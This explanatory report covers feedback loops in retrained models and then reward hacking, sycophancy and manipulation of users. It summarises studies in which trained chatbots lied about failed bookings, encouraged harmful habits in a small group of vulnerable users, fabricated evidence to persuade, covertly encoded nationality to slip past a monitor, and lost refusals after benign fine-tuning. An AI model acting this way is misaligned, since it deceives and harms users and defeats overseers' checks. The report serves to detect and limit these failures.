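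The long-run value is α/(1 + δ − β), and retraining converges to it from any starting point if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. A negative β describes self-defeating predictions, such as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be quiet and makes it busy by sending everyone there.

In the second row, the predictions grow without limit, but the songs stay in the right order because they all start from zero. If a worse song starts with a higher prediction, it can stay ahead permanently. Suppose that song A has quality 1 and song B has quality 0.5, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 1 for B. With β = 0.5, A overtakes B at the third update. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, B's lead grows from 1 to 1.4, 2 and 2.9, and A never catches up. Adding a penalty of 3 lets A overtake B at the fourth update.

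The penalty restores the order but shrinks the predictions, reducing a signal of 0.2 to 0.08. This doesn't affect a ranked list, but if a refund assistant escalates claims whose predicted risk of fraud is above 30%, the shrunken predictions might never reach that threshold.

If only the order matters, the service can instead rescale each model to a fixed overall size before release. Hardt proves that this leads to the right order for any positive β, unless the first model is exactly backwards. But this method is slow when the influence is strong. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, it could take about six updates to halve the error, where the error is the tangent of half the angle between the model and the signal.

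The ranking is also less reliable if the model influences some songs more than others. Suppose song A has a signal of 0.2 and β = 0.5, while song B has a signal of 0.15 and β = 1.5, perhaps because its listeners rely on the service's playlists. With δ = 3, the predictions settle at 0.057 for A and 0.060 for B, so B wrongly ranks above A. Raising δ to 9 corrects the order, but the predictions are then only about 0.02, and random noise in real data could easily hide the difference between them. Hardt's results are proofs about an idealised learner with unlimited data, so they don't show how large this problem would be in practice.

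### Measuring the influence

The update rule also lets developers work out β from three successive models. The stable signal is the same each time, so it cancels when they subtract one model from the next:

$$\beta=(1+\delta)\,\frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}$$

In the first row of the table, the multiples rise by 0.1 and then by 0.05, so β is 0.5. In the third row, the second rise is 37.5% of the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ = 4 gives 1.5. Once the developers know β, they can also recover the unshrunken signal of 0.2.

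Hardt suggests using the result to go directly to the stable model of the original problem, which has no penalty. This is a bad idea when β is above 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, that model is −0.4 times s, so it recommends the worst songs most. It is stable because its predictions come true. It predicts that people will listen to good songs less, and they do because those songs get so little promotion. The service should rank songs by the recovered signal instead.

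The calculation gives the wrong β if the world changes between updates. Suppose β is 0.5 and the multiples have gone from 0.2 to 0.3, and then a summer festival raises α to 0.25. The next multiple is 0.4 instead of 0.35, so the two rises are equal and β appears to be 1. If α had fallen to 0.15, the multiple would have stayed at 0.3 and the model would have appeared to have no influence.

Real data usually mix both kinds of change, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls external and internal shifts. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to this mixture by treating the stable model as a moving target, and works out when retraining can keep up with it. Hardt proves that if the influence always stays far enough below 1 + δ, the effect of the first model fades even in a changing world, although retraining may never settle.

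An A/B test avoids the problem because both versions run under the same conditions. During the festival, the service could use the model with a multiple of 0.2 for one random group of listeners and the model with a multiple of 0.3 for another. The listening figures would be 0.35 and 0.40 times s. Dividing the difference of 0.05 by the difference of 0.1 between the multiples gives the correct β of 0.5.

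### Strong influence and few deployments

A sharp cutoff violates the classic condition, however small the update. Suppose a school predicts one dropout risk each year for a group of similar pupils. If the prediction is above 50%, the school tutors them and they all graduate. Otherwise they all drop out. A prediction of 0% leads to a dropout rate of 100%, and retraining on that year gives a prediction of 100%. The tutoring then works, so the next prediction is 0% again, and no prediction ever comes true. The numbers follow an example by Perdomo and colleagues. The setting is realistic: *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence that graduation rates in Wisconsin schools jump at such a cutoff.

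Farina and Perdomo propose that developers deploy a random mixture of models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the mixture produced. A "no-regret" algorithm can find such a mixture. Over many rounds, its average loss gets as close as desired to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among all the models the algorithm has deployed gives an approximately stable mixture, however strongly or suddenly people react. Suitable algorithms include common forms of gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, and retraining on all past rounds instead of only the latest one. If the school retrained on all past rounds, its predictions would run 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and settle towards 50%.

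This can take a lot of releases. For convex losses, which have a single valley, the guaranteed gap from stability shrinks with the square root of the number of deployments, so a gap one-tenth as large can take a hundred times as many. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) therefore look for a method that needs fewer. After each release, their algorithm measures which way the model should move to fit the new data better, and uses this to rule out part of the remaining range of models. It then calculates the weights of the mixture without releasing anything more. The number of deployments is roughly proportional to

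$$d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and ε the remaining gap. Each tenfold reduction in the gap now costs about the same number of extra releases. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when ε is small.

The formula suits a credit score with 20 parameters much better than a language model with billions. The proofs also require a convex loss, which large neural networks don't have. Without one, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Two customers with identical claims could also get different decisions because the shop drew different models. If the influence is weak enough to meet the classic condition, the developers can average the mixture's parameters into a single stable model.

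Selective labels undermine these guarantees, even if a lender's decisions have no effect on anyone's behaviour. The worst-case method that Valdrighi and colleagues propose doesn't restore guaranteed convergence, but it does keep the model within a certain distance of the stable one. If missing labels put each update off by at most κ, and each round passes on a share η of any difference between models, the long-run distance is at most

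$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}$$

With η = 0.5, the bound is twice the error of a single update, and with η = 0.9 it is ten times that error. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier deployments can make retraining converge faster and in more cases. But in the lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a method that reused earlier data did almost exactly as well as ordinary retraining on accepted applicants, presumably because the earlier data left out the same sort of people.

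### Why stability isn't alignment

In Hardt's example, a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality, yet suitably regularised retraining will eventually rank items by quality. The mathematics would be the same if the 10% depended on how alarming the headline is instead. A stable signal is whatever part of the measured outcome the model doesn't control, and it may have little to do with the goal. If the shop trained its assistant on customers' ratings, the most stable signal might be that people like getting money, and retraining would steadily lead the assistant to pay every claim.

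A stable model can also sustain the harm it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges people more interest if it expects them to default, which makes default more likely. Suppose that 10% of a group would default anyway, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the actual risk through higher interest. The stable prediction is 20%, because 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%. The bank's model is then perfectly calibrated, even though the higher interest causes half of the defaults. The radiotherapy model that led doctors to withhold treatment from the patients who would have benefited most had the same effect, as did the recommender that kept Bob believing in conspiracy theories.

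Choosing the optimal model instead of a stable one wouldn't solve this, because the optimal model is still the one whose predictions fit best. For the school, the lowest possible squared error is 0.25, which comes from predicting exactly 50%. With that prediction, no pupil gets tutoring and all of them drop out. Predicting 51% would keep them all in school, but the error would be 0.26, so a school that chose its model by accuracy would choose the one that predicts 50%.

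It is better to separate the prediction from the decision. The school could predict each pupil's chance of graduating with and without tutoring, then tutor those whose chance would improve. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might predict the risk of default at each interest rate. This would remove the self-fulfilling part of the forecast, and the bank could choose the rate according to its goals. But customers might still change their finances to look safer, so the bank would have to keep checking whether the old patterns still hold.

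### Retraining with less distortion

The shop should start by estimating how much its assistant changes the claims it receives. An ordinary A/B test shows how individual customers respond to a decision, but it can miss the effect of cheats sharing tips, because a trick that works on one version soon spreads to customers assigned to the other. The shop could instead pay small claims instantly in some randomly chosen countries and ask for more evidence in the rest, then compare how many claims arrive and how many are false. Miller and colleagues propose using such evidence to model how the data respond to each possible system, then choosing the system that should do best after release. This needs less data than trial and error if the assumed form of the response is about right. The shop should judge which system is best by how many honest customers it keeps and how much fraud it prevents, as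 well as by accuracy.

It also needs data that the assistant didn't shape. The obvious source is claims from the countries or customers that employees have always handled, and every stored case should record which version of the assistant was in use. For language models, the equivalent is text that earlier versions didn't write. Hardt shows that if 10% of each new training set is fresh, high-quality data and the rest comes from the latest model, 35% of the first model's error remains after ten rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and each round add a batch as large as the original dataset, 10% of it fresh, 81% remains. Keeping the old data makes training steadier, which helped the school's predictions settle, but early mistakes also take longer to fade. The fresh data must reflect the current goal too, or retraining will reliably move the system towards the old one.

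Regularisation is a useful safeguard when the influence is strong or uncertain. In Hardt's model, a penalty of δ = 2β is always enough if β is positive, so a developer who thinks β could be as high as 1.5 might choose a penalty of 3. Regularisation shrinks the scores, so the shop should then check any fixed thresholds against claims that employees have decided.

Finally, the shop should release fewer versions and collect more data from each. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare updating the live model after every case with collecting many cases before each release. Frequent releases work well if the model's influence on the data is weak. If the influence is strong, waiting tends to converge in fewer releases but needs more data. Cursor uses a five-hour cycle because its training needs data from the current model. Waiting suits refund fraud better, since cheats may take weeks to discover which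 claims a new version will approve, and figures from its first few days mostly describe customers who are still reacting to the old one. The shop could release a retrained assistant each quarter and use temporary rules for anything urgent, recording the dates of those rules so that nobody later mistakes their effects for the model's.

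## Detecting and limiting reward hacking and manipulation of users

Fraudsters adapt to a refund assistant for their own benefit. The assistant can also get better feedback without improving outcomes, because training reinforces any behaviour that tends to come before a high score. If the shop rewards high ratings, the assistant can earn them by settling claims well or in at least three other ways.

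The assistant could exploit a flaw in the measurement, for example by asking for a rating only right after paying a refund. It could please customers by telling them that their money is on its way when the payment has failed. It could also change how customers judge it. If months of instant refunds teach them to resent any check, they will rate careful handling lower, and a lenient assistant will look better by comparison.

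Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward hacking in terms of a gap between the true objective, r*, and the proxy, r̃:

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^*(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y)$$

Here x is the situation and y is the system's output. A system hacks its reward when training moves it towards outputs that raise r̃ but lower r*. This definition fits the first two cases well. In the third, r* may change too, as Bob's preferences did once he believed the conspiracy theories. More accurate ratings wouldn't help in that case, because they would only reflect what the assistant had taught customers to want.

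### How training amplifies flattery

The best-studied way of pleasing the rater is sycophancy, in which a model endorses what the user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes this more common. Let π_base be the model before such training, r the reward and β the strength of the training. In the ideal case, the trained model is

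$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{E_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

so replies with a high reward become more likely. If g is 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for any other reply, the rate of agreement changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}(g,\;e^{\beta r})}{E_{\text{base}}[e^{\beta r}]}$$

Agreement therefore becomes more common if it goes together with a high value of e^{βr} among the replies the model already gives.

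Suppose a shop's guarantee doesn't cover a bowl that a customer dropped, but he insists that it does, and the assistant initially agrees with him 30% of the time. Replies that correct him score 0. In the middle column below, every reply that agrees with him scores 1. In the last column, 90% of agreeing replies score −1, and the other 10% score 4 because they are very charming.

| Training strength β | Agreement if it always scores 1 | Agreement if it usually scores −1 and occasionally 4 |
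|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 32% | 29% |
| 1 | 54% | 71% |

The average agreeing reply in the last column scores −0.5, so a developer who checked only averages would think the reward discouraged flattery. Light training reduces flattery slightly, but stronger training favours the few charming replies and more than doubles it, so a developer could draw the wrong conclusion from a short trial.

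Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

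It is less clear how much of this comes from the people whose choices train reward models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points among voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, compared with −2.3 points in a dataset from annotators in five countries.

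These findings are compatible. People can prefer flattery only slightly on average while a reward model trained on their choices scores it higher on a large minority of questions. Training then amplifies the preference on those questions. Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because that person may share the answer's mistake. If so, ratings from a product's users would be more biased toward flattery than ratings from hired annotators.

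A model may also flatter people without new training. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles were synthetic, but there is little downside to the shop giving its assistant a customer's order history without a description of their personality.

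### A controlled test of manipulation

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers repeatedly train a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers then trained it to behave more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones, and repeated the process with the new version. They stopped when user satisfaction no longer rose.

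| Setting | Simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants to give in to a harmful habit and likes encouragement | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | Can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislikes hearing about errors | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Is unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and will enjoy it at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
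| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These habits emerged within a few rounds, although the original model had shown little of them apart from some sycophancy and some bad advice.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users independent-minded and averse to harmful encouragement. Only 2% remained gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those 2% and to give everyone else proper advice. For example, if encouragement earns 1 point from a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else, encouraging everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user, while encouraging only the vulnerable ones would gain 0.02. That gain is tiny, but nothing in the reward offsets it. The model had to be able to tell the users apart, but the effect persisted even when their descriptions didn't say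 that they were gullible.

Standard evaluations mostly missed the change. On public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Such tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Even a random audit of 100 real conversations would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users if they make up 2% of the total.

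One test of manipulation can't replace another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated others in each of six settings. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, so a model that rarely manipulated others in a negotiation could easily do so often in an office task.

The first of two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, which could have reassured a developer who relied on them.

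They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the model being trained stopped lying about successful bookings and instead talked users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter detected lies more easily than discouraging remarks, so these remarks stayed in the training data.

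Reading the model's reasoning would have been an unreliable check. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before answering, the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

### Simulated users, real users and newer models

Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their setup are unrealistic, especially the users who enjoy a harmful choice and then reward the chatbot for it. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models were more sycophantic than the real people they talked to, but simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. If simulated users are too easy to please, they may also reward manipulation too much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their mind, so a test without people can't establish that manipulation works.

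The 2% result partly addresses these objections, because it requires only a small group of users to behave like the simulated ones. The effect showed little sign of weakening when the researchers made the group even smaller. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real conversations with Claude. Groups of vulnerable people of roughly this size do exist, though they won't necessarily reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues also cite a user study by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about factual and coding questions. This is direct evidence of deception, though the stakes were much lower.

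The original experiment also produced harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which is more than three times the size of the Llama model. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained two small Qwen3 models to play a prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, a London court. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a simulated juror and earned a reward for any increase in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented claims easier to identify.

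When a juror initially put the chance of guilt at 10%, the smaller model raised that estimate by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training also increased fabrication in two settings that the models hadn't trained on, house sales and nutrition advice. Logical arguments also tended to accompany larger shifts in belief, so the models didn't need to lie to do well, but the reward didn't distinguish logical arguments from invented claims.

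Some of the fabrications may have been unintentional. As training went on, the models became worse at recognising invented claims when Wei and colleagues asked whether the claims were true. A search for deliberate deception would miss a model that can no longer tell which claims the evidence supports.

The results make it unlikely that the 2024 findings were specific to one old model. However, both experiments used small models and simulated people, and neither measured how often leading chatbots manipulate real users.

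### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a milder case with real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained Meta's chatbot to earn more "love reactions", the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers chose this signal partly because new users who gave hearts more often were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week.

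The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million past examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. They then trained three new versions. All had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), which separate reward models scored, but the weight on hearts varied. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the results were:

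| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | Aggressive weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score (measured offline) | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Visible reward hacking, according to Meta | No | No | Yes |

People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye even when users weren't ending the conversation, sometimes in every reply.

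The goodbyes were the most obvious symptom, but they probably explain little of the gain. If adding a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of replies with one from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The rest presumably came from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone, which some users may simply have enjoyed. But the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warm reply can easily be bad advice.

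The moderate version also behaved worse than the last row suggests. Its goodbyes nearly tripled, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A developer who waited for obviously strange conversations would have noticed the problem late. The moderate weight's benefit was also uncertain, since the true increase in hearts could plausibly have been between 1% and 19%.

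Han and colleagues conclude that such hacks put a hard limit on how strongly they can train for hearts. Their experiment is good evidence that training harder on a weak proxy brings more side effects. We can't tell from it whether users were better off with either version, because hearts were the only reaction they reported from the A/B test.

### Limits on movement and second opinions

Meta had already taken common precautions, including a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the old model's. In the formula of Shapira and colleagues, a stronger penalty means a smaller β, which slows the growth of flattery but doesn't remove the incentive to flatter.

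Limiting how far training moves a model on average also gives small groups of users only weak protection. Suppose a model initially encourages vulnerable users' harmful habits 1% of the time, and after training it always does. The KL divergence for those users is then at least ln 100, or about 4.6. If they are 2% of all users and nothing changes for the rest, the average across all users can be as low as 0.09. Developers should therefore also look for the conversations in which the model has moved furthest.

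Meta's other precaution was to use several reward models, but each scored replies to a different set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't directly check the replies being trained to earn hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only if a reply is also helpful enough. This should work better than adding the scores together, because a high score for hearts could no longer make up for an unhelpful reply.

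Wei and colleagues tested a more direct version, in which an AI judge subtracted points for each prohibited tactic. Prohibited tactics fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. When the researchers first trained the models on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72% and 61%. However, the models also gained less persuasiveness. With the penalty alone, the smaller model's effect on the juror grew by 27%, compared with roughly 75% when training rewarded only belief.

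These reductions may be overstated, because the same AI model played the juror, imposed the penalties and audited the results. If the prosecutor learned to hide its fabrications from that model, the audit would count this as an improvement. Distortions of fact also fell less than coercive tactics did, which is consistent with subtle lies being harder to penalise.

Two milder measures were less effective. Describing the prohibited tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the models soon returned to them during training, even when their reasoning referred to the rules. Wei and colleagues also trained the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, but the models still used prohibited tactics about as often as before, since recognising a false claim didn't remove the reward for making it.

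### Protected evaluators and approval of each step

A system has more ways to cheat if it can influence the evaluation itself. In the first of three examples in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which almost any code would pass. The measured reward rose, but performance on a separate set of high-quality tests stayed poor.

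That separate set is an evaluator the system can't change. The shop's audit is another, provided employees work from the original photos and payment records, not the assistant's summary. Such an evaluator prevents tampering but not deception. In the booking experiment, the chatbot had no access to the user's thumbs-up button but got a positive rating by lying.

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what the system has a reason to plan for. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to raise the total of the present reward and all later ones:

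$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

where γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA uses only

$$r_t^{I}+r_t^{A}$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. For instance, an assistant that writes a claim summary would earn approval if the summary looked accurate and complete to an employee. It would earn nothing extra if a slanted summary led to a higher score for a later decision.

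In the programming test, MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code. In the second example, a loan decision, the model first had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten application alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to covertly convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten application. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the decisions didn't depend on nationality.

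In the third, a simple grid game, the agent had to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but training with MONA did not.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In the loan example, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The model being trained soon learned again to hint at nationality without the monitor detecting it, because a summary with a hidden hint led to a better-scoring decision. Approval has to reflect whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, without using the step's actual result.

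This requirement is awkward for anyone who wants to learn from outcomes. In the simulated shop, showing buyers the results before they rated a chatbot made it much more honest. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that such ratings can give an agent a reason to manipulate the results over several steps. One compromise is to keep outcomes out of the reward for each case and use them between training rounds to correct the overseers' guidelines. Outcomes still have some influence on training this way, so it probably weakens the protection a little.

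MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. Each therapy chat in the 2024 experiment consisted of a single reply, so MONA would have changed nothing if the approval had still come from users. MONA may stop a system from finding a good strategy that its overseers don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of January 2025 probably didn't need it and recommended better monitoring first, since those systems could do only limited harm. The case for MONA is stronger for an agent that works for hours on tasks its overseers can't easily check.

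No experiment has compared all these defences, but the evidence suggests that they protect against different things:

| Defence | Flaws in the measurement | Pleasing the rater | Changing the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on movement | Slows the exploitation | Slows it | Slows it, but can miss a small group |
| Second reward model or AI judge | Helps if the judge can see the flaw | Helps with obvious lies and flattery | Little help if it sees one conversation at a time |
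| Evaluator the system can't alter | Prevents tampering | Little help | Little help |
| Approval of each step | Removes the incentive for multi-step hacks | No help within a single reply | Removes the incentive to change people for the sake of later ratings |
| Independent outcome check | Detects hacks that worsen the outcome | Detects it if the truth comes out | Needs people the system hasn't influenced |

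For the refund assistant, the most useful combination is probably to weight ratings cautiously, keep records that the assistant can't edit, and run an independent audit. The first two reduce the opportunities for hacking, and the audit can catch some of what remains. Nie and colleagues likewise found that training for engagement worked when they combined it with close monitoring and safeguards against overfitting.

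### When users can expose cheating

Cursor's argument that real users will object to cheating is most convincing when users notice failures quickly, as they often do in programming. But a traveller may give a chatbot a thumbs-up for booking a hotel and only later discover that the booking doesn't exist.

Other users never discover the problem. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which people came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and then seemed to act on them. Some ended relationships or lost money, but most still believed the falsehoods. Such people are more likely to thank the chatbot than to warn its developers, unlike the users who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted.

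Some users may deliberately give dishonest feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to spread false information through a model's answers, even though the attackers could only rate those answers. The shop should therefore cap how much any one customer, or any group of linked accounts, can influence training.

Users' complaints are worth collecting because they reveal failures that auditors did not think to look for. But a lack of complaints is reassuring only if users could have recognised the failure and had a reason to report it.

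### Warning signs

None of these signs proves that a system is hacking its reward, but each is a good reason to pause training on the signal and read some conversations:

- The reward rises while audited outcomes stay flat or get worse. The shop should plot both for every version, using an audit that played no part in training.

- A phrase or habit spreads quickly. Meta could have caught the goodbyes early by comparing the most common phrases before and after training. Habits that disappear matter too, such as follow-up questions.

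- The system attempts fewer difficult tasks. A booking assistant that talks people out of travelling will have fewer failed bookings, so its developers should also count how many requests end in a booking.

- Similar cases get different treatment. Staff can submit the same claim several times, changing only what the customer seems to be like. If a trusting customer gets worse advice than a sceptical one, the average rating may be hiding it.

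- The gains come mostly from a few users or one kind of conversation, especially an emotional one.

- A safety filter rejects a growing share of the training data. In the 2024 experiment, it rejected a large fraction of conversations in most settings. The filter was doing its job, but the rejections also meant that users were rewarding harmful behaviour, and some of it was bound to get through.

- Regular users become happier with the system while new users, or people in a holdout group, don't. The regulars may have learned to use it well, or it may have changed what they expect. Asking both groups to judge the same set of replies, without saying which system wrote them, would help to tell these apart.

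## Keeping earlier safeguards intact through repeated updates

An update can do harm even when the feedback behind it is accurate. Suppose the shop retrains its assistant on a month of glassware claims, all of which employees have checked and labelled correctly. The new version handles broken glass better, but it no longer tells customers that they can speak to an employee, although a fixed limit in the shop's goal record requires it to. None of the examples taught it to stop, but none reinforced the behaviour either, and training changed weights that both behaviours depend on. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

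Average scores can hide the loss of an earlier safeguard. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a shop's old assistant handles 900 of 1,000 test claims correctly and the new one handles 920. The new one may have corrected 80 errors and introduced 60 new ones. Its negative flip rate would then be 6.7%, or 60 of the 900 claims the old one got right. If the law requires a refund for those 60 claims, the shop should reject the update despite its higher score. As the paper's title suggests, no single warning sign predicts these flips across tasks, so developers have to test for them.

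### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but further training on ordinary data can undo some of that training. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets to produce 138 new versions. Of these, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the original model. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 examples of general instructions, it began its answer with advice to research the bank's security. It still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems.

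Training on general instructions usually weakened refusals, while training on maths problems or medical exam questions mostly didn't. But the maths problems raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 23 to 35 points. Training runs that differed only in their random seed could also end up as much as 26 points apart. A developer therefore can't assume that every model produced by a training recipe is safe because one of them passed a test.

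The new versions still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity and applied it unchanged to the new versions. At the end of the user's request, it separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, though, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. The distinction had less influence on the answer in these versions. Developers may therefore be able to repair refusals without retraining the model to make the distinction, but they have to test a model's answers as well as its internal activity.

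Later training on people's preferences may not repair the damage by itself. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions models expressed during training. Fine-tuning on real chats made a small Llama model's answers about immigration 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral, and most of this change came in the first tenth of training. Standard preference training usually changed opinions much less, because the preferred and rejected replies expressed nearly the same values. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in supportive answers on climate change with one method. If the shop accidentally trains away its assistant's caution, customers' ratings are unlikely to restore it unless customers compare replies that differ in caution.

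### Fitting new preferences without losing old ones

Continual alignment means updating a model repeatedly as preferences and rules change. Chen and colleagues summarise it as minimising

$$L_{\text{align}}=L_{\text{pref}}^{(t)}(\theta)+\lambda R(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t})-\gamma M_{<t}$$

L_pref measures how badly a model with weights θ fits the preferences that apply at update t. R is a penalty that grows as the model's policy, π_θ, moves away from the earlier versions that developers validated, π_{<t}. M_{<t} stands for the use of stored examples of earlier preferences, such as old claims that developers replay during training. The minus sign means that using these examples well lowers the total. λ and γ determine how much the penalty and the stored examples count.

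Existing methods emphasise different parts of this formula. CPPO weights training examples to balance improvement against stability, COPR uses the best policies from earlier stages as targets, and LifeAlign condenses recent preferences into a long-term memory.

Replay doesn't always require old data, which helps a company that has to delete customers' records. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes freezing a copy of the model before each round of training and using it to generate examples of earlier tasks. Training then penalizes the new model if its predictions on those examples change. In a toy experiment with four tasks, such as adding and sorting numbers, self-generated replay eliminated forgetting. However, the generated examples will also preserve the old model's mistakes.

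This becomes a problem when the old behaviour is what has to change. Under version 1 of its goal, suppose the shop's assistant passed only 10% of claims above 50 euros to an employee. Version 2 requires it to pass all of them. At the same time, the assistant must keep offering every customer a route to an employee, but the new training examples seldom mention this and would by themselves reduce the rate from 100% to 40%. If a is the rate that the new examples favour and b is the old rate, a simple version of the first two terms is

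$$(p-a)^2+\lambda(p-b)^2,\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\quad p=\frac{a+\lambda b}{1+\lambda}$$

| Weight on old behaviour, λ | Large claims passed to an employee (should rise to 100%) | Customers offered a route to an employee (should stay at 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 | 55% | 70% |
| 9 | 19% | 94% |

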